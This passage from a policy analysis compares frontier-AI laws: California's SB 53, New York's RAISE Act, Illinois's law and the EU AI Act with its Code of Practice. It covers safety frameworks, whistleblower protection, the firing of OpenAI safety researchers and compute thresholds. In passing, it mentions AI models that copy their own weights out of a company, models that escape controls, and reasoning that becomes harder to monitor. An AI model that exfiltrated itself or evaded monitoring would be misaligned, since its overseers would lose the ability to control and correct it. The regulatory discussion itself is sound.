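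Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The secrecy is partly justified, because a good summary might explain exactly how a model could escape its controls. But it also means that after eleven months, outsiders still cannot directly judge whether the summaries are useful.

### False statements and redactions

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. "Materially" means that the error has to matter, so a wrong date in a footnote would not normally count.

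The exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly believed its model was safe but had not looked at its test results would probably fail the second condition. If a company tested carefully but missed a danger, it would probably meet both, which is fair because models often surprise their developers.

This ban may apply more broadly than the framework duty. It is not limited to documents that SB 53 requires, so it could cover a blog post, an interview or a voluntary safety policy. If a company falsely told the public that it was following a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, the attorney general could argue that it had misled people about how it manages that risk. The ban would not stop the company from openly abandoning the policy.

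Companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the type of material removed and the reason, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These grounds are legitimate, but each company decides for itself when they apply. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general obtain the unredacted protocol. California's SB 53 has no such provision, although the five-year rule should preserve the unredacted version for any later investigation.

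### Whom SB 53's whistleblower rules protect

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has followed its framework, so SB 53 relies partly on employees to speak up. It bars frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from preventing those disclosures through company policy or a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This would include someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities but probably exclude an engineer who notices a problem while working on something else. The word "employee" also makes it unclear whether contractors are covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.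 Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53. The special protection for covered employees matters most when they see a catastrophic danger but the company has not clearly broken any rule.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. Either the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or the company has violated SB 53. The protection then covers disclosures to four kinds of recipient:

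- the state attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The list leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. It also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own reports, so an employee relying on this section would do better to report to the attorney general.

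Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation to the person who complained, and brief its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a complaint with any officer or director the complaint accuses.

The rules on proof favour employees. An employee must first show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a much higher standard than "more likely than not", that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. A successful employee can recover legal fees. A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider the effect on other employees who might be afraid to speak.

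### Would the law have protected OpenAI's three researchers?

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the case. The public accounts conflict, and important facts remain unknown.

The researchers said OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that the one reason OpenAI gave, orally and without details, was the way Korbak communicated with METR. Balesni recalled being accused of speaking "too much" to outside safety organisations, with the implication of having leaked company secrets, and denied leaking any. Wang was dismissed over access to an executive's email, but replied that the access had once been necessary for work and that the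 IT department had not removed it despite a request, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote in a joint letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had notified an executive after accidentally opening a sensitive email.

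OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the letter described. It denied that safety concerns played any part in the firings and agreed with the letter's recommendations, including keeping outside safety assessors inside the company. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the violations happened more than once and were not limited to work with an outside evaluator. It has not published the evidence. METR declined to comment.

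The three, or at least the two who had investigated a major safety incident, probably had a good claim to be covered employees. Their contacts with METR are a bigger problem, because METR is a private nonprofit and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to such groups. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), knew of no other law that would protect them. He thought the law probably should not protect such disclosures, but withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

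Korbak may have a better argument that does not depend on METR. In a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak described months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking, and suspected that these warnings were the real reason for the dismissal. If the warnings went to a manager, they went to one of the recipients SB 53 covers. Korbak would still have to show reasonable cause to believe that the loss of monitoring posed a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or that OpenAI had violated SB 53, and a general disagreement about research priorities would not be enough.

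If Korbak could then show that the warnings probably contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired Korbak anyway for mishandling information. A general reference to lost trust would be unlikely to meet that standard. The company would need to show what Korbak did and perhaps how it had treated other employees who did the same. SB 53 could therefore make OpenAI give a court an explanation that it has declined to give in public. The law would not protect an employee who had broken a legitimate security policy and would have been fired regardless.

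The case also matters for outside evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. Nolan reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had only six days at OpenAI. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators, but the company decides what its staff may tell them, and employees who misjudge the limit have no special protection. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz called this request a key early test of the company's good faith.

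Bullock is correct that a general right to disclose to private groups would be hard to defend, because an employee could hand security details to any organisation that called itself a safety group. A narrower rule could protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions within an investigation that the company has commissioned. The evaluator's confidentiality agreement would still cover trade secrets, and it would be harder for a company to invite scrutiny and then punish the people who helped with it.

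### What New York adds

The final RAISE Act repeats most of SB 53's duties, including the ten topics, the 30-day rule and the ban on false statements. It differs most in who supervises the companies. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries. Companies can report internal use on a different schedule only if the office agrees, whereas in California they choose the schedule themselves and notify the state.

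The text from the New York State Senate also authorises the New York office to adopt regulations to implement the Act and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. These could include requiring companies to provide more information after an incident or to send the office their safety frameworks. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services the much narrower power to recognise federal standards for incident reporting. If companies' frameworks prove too vague, New York may be able to respond by regulation, whereas California would probably need a new statute or a successful lawsuit.

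New York's law gives the office more specific wording to apply. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the ten topics, while SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A company that writes one vague document for both states would therefore be taking a greater risk in New York, though how much greater won't be clear until the office issues rules or the attorney general brings a case.

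New York also requires large developers to identify their owners. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement, renewed every two years or sooner if the information changes. The statement gives the company's names, its offices in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded company lists only those who own at least half of it. A frontier developer that goes public could therefore have much less to disclose than before, although securities law would require it to publish other information.

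The large developers pay for the office in proportional shares. Its funding therefore does not depend on the state's annual budget, which should help it hire people who understand the technology. The fees alone do not guarantee that it can compete with the salaries AI companies offer.

New York's law protects employees less than California's does. The final Act has no whistleblower section, so anyone who reports a danger there must rely on general employment law. New York did, however, give its supervisor broader powers than California did.

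### What Illinois adds, and when

Illinois copied New York's ownership disclosures and fees but requires companies to renew their statements every year. It also requires large developers to publish risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare models automatically. Its most important addition is a yearly independent audit.

Commentators disagree about which Illinois duties start in 2027 and which in 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins says in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) that the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that certain obligations start a year later. The enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly sets a separate starting date for only three sets of duties.

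| Duty in Illinois | Start |
|---|---|
| Ownership disclosure and fees | 1 January 2027 |
| Writing, following and publishing a safety framework | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual independent audit | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if later |
| Transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incident reports, the ban on false statements and whistleblower protection | No separate date, so 1 January 2027 with the Act as a whole |

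The last row gives the natural reading of the Illinois statute. On that reading, from January 2027 a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it has carried out under its safety framework, but it does not need to have a framework until 2028. The gap should matter little for companies that California already covers, since they can use the framework they wrote for SB 53. But a company that disputed its duties could use the gap to argue for reporting less in 2027.

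Illinois's whistleblower rules mostly follow California's. The anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly briefings match those in SB 53 almost word for word, although Davis Wright Tremaine counts enhanced internal reporting among the Act's distinctive features. Illinois adds protection for reports to the state's supervising agency, but leaves out California's rule that shifts the burden of proof to the company. That omission could make a retaliation case harder to win.

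Illinois offers wider protection. The Act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act so that no employer may retaliate against an employee, whether or not they work on safety, for disclosing in good faith any violation of the new AI law. The new clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, although the Whistleblower Act's clauses on violations of state or federal law in general name public bodies, government agencies or supervisors. Read literally, the new clause could protect an employee who told an outside evaluator that a company had ignored its framework. A court might interpret it more narrowly, and it covers violations of the AI law rather than dangers in general. Even so, it comes closer than California's law to protecting the kind of contact at issue in the OpenAI case.

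### Is disclosure the right place to start?

The argument for laws like these is that it is uncertain which safeguards work, and disclosure produces evidence that can guide stricter rules later. *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues, traces the idea to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 is a first step, and California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research.

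*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, reaches a similar conclusion. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, and because transparency laws hold developers to their own safety commitments. Anthropic's frequent changes to its own tests support the first reason.

But the argument depends on both trust and verification, and SB 53 is stronger on trust. The state receives summaries that companies write of assessments they design themselves, and it has no routine access to the redacted material. Employees can report problems, but the special protection covers only some of them, and only when they speak to the right people. The first public evidence from the state will also be limited. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report that combines and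 anonymises what covered employees have disclosed, so it may show how many people are worried but not which company they are worried about.

Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California has yet to settle basic questions such as how detailed a framework should be. They also disclose that one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show that the companies and their supervisors recruit from the same small group of people with the relevant expertise, which does not make the report's argument wrong.

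Critics think that politics, more than uncertainty, explains why the law is so light. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, argued that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, trading away provisions on safety and liability. The history partly supports this. The sponsors gave up independent audits to reduce opposition, and Illinois adopted them a year later, which suggests that the idea was not premature. It is less clear that politics explains the loss of the ban on unreasonably risky releases, because unreasonable risk was hard to define.

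One can support starting with disclosure and still think that the states should now go further. Disclosure was supposed to produce evidence, and some emerged in the summer of 2026, though much of it came from outside investigators rather than from reports that the laws required. In August, even OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request is consistent with the industry's reluctance to slow down alone, since an amended law would bind competitors too.

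Some of the ideas that the governors rejected are returning. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend ways to strengthen California's AI safety laws. The order also includes the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). SB 1047, the bill he vetoed two years earlier, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In New York, a bill by Senator Gounardes, *An Act to amend the general business law*, would require the new office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. If it passed, a company could break the law by writing an inadequate framework as well as by failing to follow an adequate one.

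## What does the EU AI Act require of the most capable models?

The EU AI Act requires the companies behind the most capable models to test them for dangers, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The requirement to reduce risk is stricter than what the state laws demand. SB 53, for example, makes a company describe how it approaches catastrophic risk and then follow its own description. Most of the detail on how to reduce risk under the Act is in the voluntary Code of Practice, and most of what companies write under the Code goes to the regulator, not the public.

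### Two sets of rules in one law

The AI Act is best known for sorting AI systems into four tiers by use. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and a model is the component that makes it work. The tiers below follow the European Commission's guide *AI Act*, which lists nine banned practices.

| Tier | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | Social scoring; emotion recognition in workplaces and schools; apps that generate nude images of people without their consent | Prohibited |
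| High-risk | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, assisting in surgery | Allowed if the system meets requirements on matters such as bias, accuracy and security |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI, or label the content |
| Minimal risk | Most other systems, such as spam filters | No special duties |

These tiers do little about catastrophic risk because they depend on a system's intended use, and chatbots aren't sold for making pathogens. One model can rank job applicants in one product and write birthday messages in another. The second product stays in the same tier even if someone tricks it into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. None of the nine bans targets weapons or hacking. The high-risk tier does include AI that controls safety in a transport network, where a failure could kill people, but the Act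 deals with catastrophic risk almost entirely elsewhere.

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, whose duties apply however customers use the model. These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has some basic duties, and more apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

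### What every provider must do

Article 53 of the Act sets four duties for all general-purpose models. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
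- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify works whose owners have opted out of AI training;
- publish a summary of the content used for training, following the AI Office's template.

The technical documentation is the most useful of these for safety. It covers the model's design, training data, computing resources and energy use, which a regulator would need when investigating an accident. The information for other companies also helps with safety. For example, a company that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model can't judge whether the assistant is safe without knowing the model's weaknesses.

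Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. That limit is sensible because a regulator can learn little from published weights about how dangerous a model is, and the provider can't take the weights back once other people have downloaded them.

The training summary mainly helps copyright owners find out whether a company used their work. It is the only one of the four documents the public can see, and many companies were slow to publish it. In late August 2026, a year after the duty began, the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

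### What Article 55 adds for systemic risk

Article 55 contains the Act's main protections against catastrophe. The European Commission summarises them as four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with standardised methods and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
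- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Act differs most from the state laws in its duty to mitigate risks. Under Article 55, the AI Office can argue that a company's safeguards are themselves inadequate. For a model on the EU market, it could dispute a judgement like OpenAI's that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, which California's attorney general cannot do under SB 53.

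That argument may be hard to win, because the Act does not define how much mitigation is enough or what level of cybersecurity is adequate. Governor Hochul's complaint about New York's original bill would apply to the Act too. The EU chose to keep the law broad and put the detail in a code that it can revise without new legislation. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years.

### How the Code of Practice works

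Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, drawing on more than 1,600 written submissions. Its transparency and copyright chapters deal with Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55. The Safety and Security chapter describes how a company should manage a dangerous model from start to finish. The steps described here follow the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

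A company begins by writing a safety framework. Much of the content resembles SB 53's ten topics, including when to test a model, which safeguards each level of danger requires, and who is responsible. For each risk with defined danger levels, the Code also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have already reached. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the AI Office may have had an estimate for dangerous hacking abilities before the company's August announcement about Astra, but the public has no way of knowing whether it did. Companies must finalise the framework at least two weeks before they put the model on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.

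Next, the company identifies the risks. It must always consider four named in the Code, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and look for other threats to public health, safety, rights and society. It then writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. The search for unlisted threats addresses a weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in most companies' frameworks.

To analyse each risk, the company gathers outside evidence, such as research papers and records of past incidents, and tests the model. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration, which might reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. The company then works out how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. It may rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical" instead of giving a number, which is realistic given how little anyone can measure, but makes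 it hard to compare companies' estimates.

The company may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks. This is close to the bans on unreasonably risky releases that the governors of California and New York rejected, except that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

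This step is awkward for Anthropic, which dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026 but remains a signatory. The Code's rule on going ahead has no exception for a company whose competitors are careless. Anthropic could try to build such an exception into its own criteria, but it would have to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

The Code lets the company choose its safeguards, provided they can withstand attempts to defeat them. Its examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and limiting initial access to a small group of vetted users, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber functions.

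The security rules are more specific and require companies to protect their models against at least two kinds of attacker. The first is an outside group equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure. The second is insiders, which under the Code include an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company. Protection against foreign governments, which can spend far more, is compulsory only if the company expects them to attack. It seems reasonable for a leading developer to expect this. A model is exempt from the security rules if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable one.

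Staff also need the authority to do all of this. A company can meet the Code's rules on responsibility by, among other things, having a board committee oversee risk, appointing a senior risk officer who does not also run research or products, and setting up an internal audit function. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were weak on the last two. The Code is much weaker on whistleblowers. It mentions not retaliating against them only as an example of a healthy company culture. Its drafters asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel, and the European Commission had launched one by August 2026.

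### The model report

Before a model goes on the market, the company must write a report on it for the AI Office. This is the most valuable document the Code produces, because it contains evidence as well as conclusions. It includes:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
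- the safeguards and their limitations;
- any available reports from outside evaluators;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

The random samples are a good idea because a company can choose a flattering summary of its results but has less control over what random samples show. The AI Office can also ask for more of them. The report must also mention developments that affect how well safeguards work, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read. In November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

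The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. A company can submit it on the day the model comes out, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. A company that delays the full report must promptly send a shorter version with its reasons for going ahead with the release. Like the state laws, the Code does not guarantee officials time to object before customers have the model.

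Companies must keep both documents up to date. They must review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it and the reason. They must revise the model report when something undermines their argument that the model is safe, such as a serious incident or a new ability. For their most capable models, they must also send an update every six months, unless the model has not changed, will soon be replaced by a more capable one, or is no more dangerous than a model they have already assessed. A company must finish the new assessment before releasing a change that would undermine its safety argument.

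### What a company gains by signing

If a company has signed the Code, the AI Office focuses on checking whether the company follows it, so the company does not have to justify its whole approach from scratch. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

Signing a code of practice does not guarantee that the regulator will find a company compliant. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". They do not create a presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to assume that a company complies unless they could show otherwise. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write for use with EU law, would create that presumption.

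A company that breaks the Code does not automatically break the law. The European Commission says the Code imposes no obligations of its own. So it seems that a signatory that ignored part of the Code would lose its easiest proof of compliance, but the Commission would still need to show a breach of the Act before imposing a fine. SB 53 is stricter in this respect, since a developer that departs from its framework breaches the law.

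The European Commission expects companies that do not sign the Code to report their measures and explain why these are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing them with the Code. These companies may also face more requests for information and model access. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but they would then be in the same position.

### Which companies have signed, and why others refused

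The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code:

- large American technology companies and AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow;
- others: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias and WRITER.

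The safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so which companies have signed is more important than how many. Most of the leading American developers have signed, but the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list of signatories.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It therefore made the same commitments on catastrophic risk as companies that signed the whole Code, but it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. In July 2025, xAI said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach.

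Meta has not signed any part of the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls it the most prominent major provider not to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Kaplan had a point about the Code's level of detail. The Act does not mention random samples, forecasts of future dangers or an attacker with €1 million. The Commission replies that these are ways of meeting existing duties, and that a company may choose others. That is legally correct, but less reassuring if the company must then explain how its methods differ from the Code's. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because staying out of the Code leaves it with less guidance on how to meet its duties.

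### What the AI Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU delayed a large part of the AI Act, but not the rules for general-purpose models. The amending law, usually called the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start applying. It gave two new dates for those rules:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, education and credit;
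- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because the technical standards companies needed were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies. They also said that starting on time would have made companies pay more to comply with rules that had not been fully explained.

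The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the Omnibus did not affect the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models, which began on 2 August as planned. The rules for these models were easier to start enforcing because they had a single regulator in Brussels and the Code already provided much of the guidance that the missing standards were supposed to provide for high-risk systems. As a result, in December 2026 the EU can enforce its rules on models that might help someone build a weapon, but its main rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are still a year away.

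The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one area by adding the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban takes effect in December 2026. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause, and it delayed very little for frontier developers.

### Who gets to read the results

Under the EU AI Act, companies give most of their safety information to the regulator, whereas the state laws require them to make more of it public. The table uses SB 53 as the example of a state law because it is already in force.

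| Information | EU, for companies following the Code | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Unredacted copy to the AI Office; public summary only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Published, with redactions |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Detailed report to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition | Summary published by the time of release |
| Risks from internal use | Covered in the framework and model report where relevant | Confidential summary to the state, usually every three months |
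| Training content | Public summary, required by the Act itself | Not covered |

The Code's condition for publication gives companies considerable freedom. A company could argue that the AI Office already has everything it needs, so a public summary would not reduce any risk. If it does publish a summary, it can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Signatories covered by California's SB 53 have to publish their frameworks anyway, so some of what Europeans can read about these companies' safety plans may be public because of that law.

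Because the reports are confidential, a company can tell the regulator exactly how testers got past its safeguards, which it could not safely publish. Officials can then judge the evidence itself instead of a summary approved by the company's lawyers. But this works only if the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports and is willing to challenge them, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is doing so. The Future Society and other groups argued in an open letter, which Uuk summarised in November 2026, that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

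California has the opposite problem, because anyone can read a published framework but nobody outside the company routinely sees the unredacted version. The two approaches would work better together, because outsiders could point out a suspicious claim and the AI Office could check it against the full report. Companies might not have to write everything twice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws mainly on the EU's Code but also on SB 53, and OpenAI already uses one framework to explain how it meets both.

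## Which models and companies does each regime cover?

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's duties for the most capable models start at 10^25 operations and have no revenue test, so they cover more models and smaller companies. Voluntary frameworks cover whatever models a company chooses. None of the legal thresholds measures danger directly, and a company could build a very capable model that the state laws do not cover.

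### The two tests in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and designed for general use across many tasks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high American thresholds to an executive order by President Biden.

SB 53, in the text from AGORA, defines frontier developers to include anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold, so a company can be covered before its model is finished. All frontier developers have the lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents. The heavier ones, including the safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under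 common control, so a small laboratory counts as large if a technology giant controls it, but not if the giant is only a minority investor without control.

Legislators narrowed these tests to win support. According to the California State Assembly, SB 53's revenue threshold was originally $100 million, and an earlier version also covered some foundation models below the compute threshold.

The laws apply to very few models so far. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts estimated only a few models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* still counted only a handful in 2026, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, a threshold meant for frontier models will soon cover many that are well behind the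 frontier.

### The EU's lower threshold, and the ways around it

The EU uses one compute threshold to identify general-purpose models and a higher one to identify the most dangerous. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines exclude specialised models, such as those for weather forecasting, even if they exceed the compute threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

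The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It can then use evidence such as benchmark results to argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end if it accepts. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months and, if that fails, again six months later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

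This right of reply makes the low threshold easier to defend, because a model trained with just over 10^25 operations may be far from the frontier by the time it is released, and its provider can argue that it is. The state laws have no such procedure, so they cover a company whose model passes 10^26 operations even if the model turns out to be weak.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but the sponsors replaced it with a yearly report to the legislature.

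### A worked example

A common formula gives a rough estimate of the operations needed to train a model:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. The factor is 6 because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models only the "active" parameters count.

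A model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

The model would cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk a ninth of the way through its training, but it would finish 10% below the threshold in the state laws.

Suppose the company then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^26. The state laws count this later training, so the model is now a frontier model. If the company had planned the extra training from the start, it was already a frontier developer when the first stage began.

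The table shows how the rules would apply to this model and a smaller one if their developers released them in all three states and the EU.

| Training compute | Developer's annual revenue | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | Any | Not covered | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
| 9 × 10^25 | Any | Not covered | Systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
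| 1.1 × 10^26 | $50 million | Lighter duties | Systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $1 billion | All duties | Systemic-risk duties, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |

The method used to estimate compute can determine whether a model near a threshold is covered. The EU guidelines allow for errors of up to 30%. With an error that large, the true figure behind the estimate of 9 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. The model would be classed as having systemic risk in the EU either way, but it might or might not be a frontier model in California. SB 53 does not prescribe a method for estimating compute.

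The EU guidelines also count the computing power used to generate artificial training data, even data that the developer throws away. They exclude failed experiments and tests of the finished model. The state laws list the original training run, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but do not mention generating data. A company that would be slightly below the states' 10^26 threshold without counting data generation would have an obvious reason to leave it out.

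### Who answers for a modified model?

Under the state laws, the company that did the large-scale training remains responsible. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The status of companies that fine-tune someone else's model is less clear, because the compute total for a frontier model includes the original training and later changes. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, so a start-up that makes small changes to a frontier model is probably not covered.

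That reading leaves a gap. Suppose one company releases the weights of the 9 × 10^25 model and another trains it further with 5 × 10^25 operations. The resulting model has taken 1.4 × 10^26 operations to train, which is above the threshold, but neither company has used 10^26. California's vetoed SB 1047 went further on modified models but would not have closed this gap. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model if the computing power cost more than $10 million and exceeded a set amount. But the original model had to be covered first, and the bill's initial threshold was also 10^26 operations, so the 9 × 10^25 model would have been too small.

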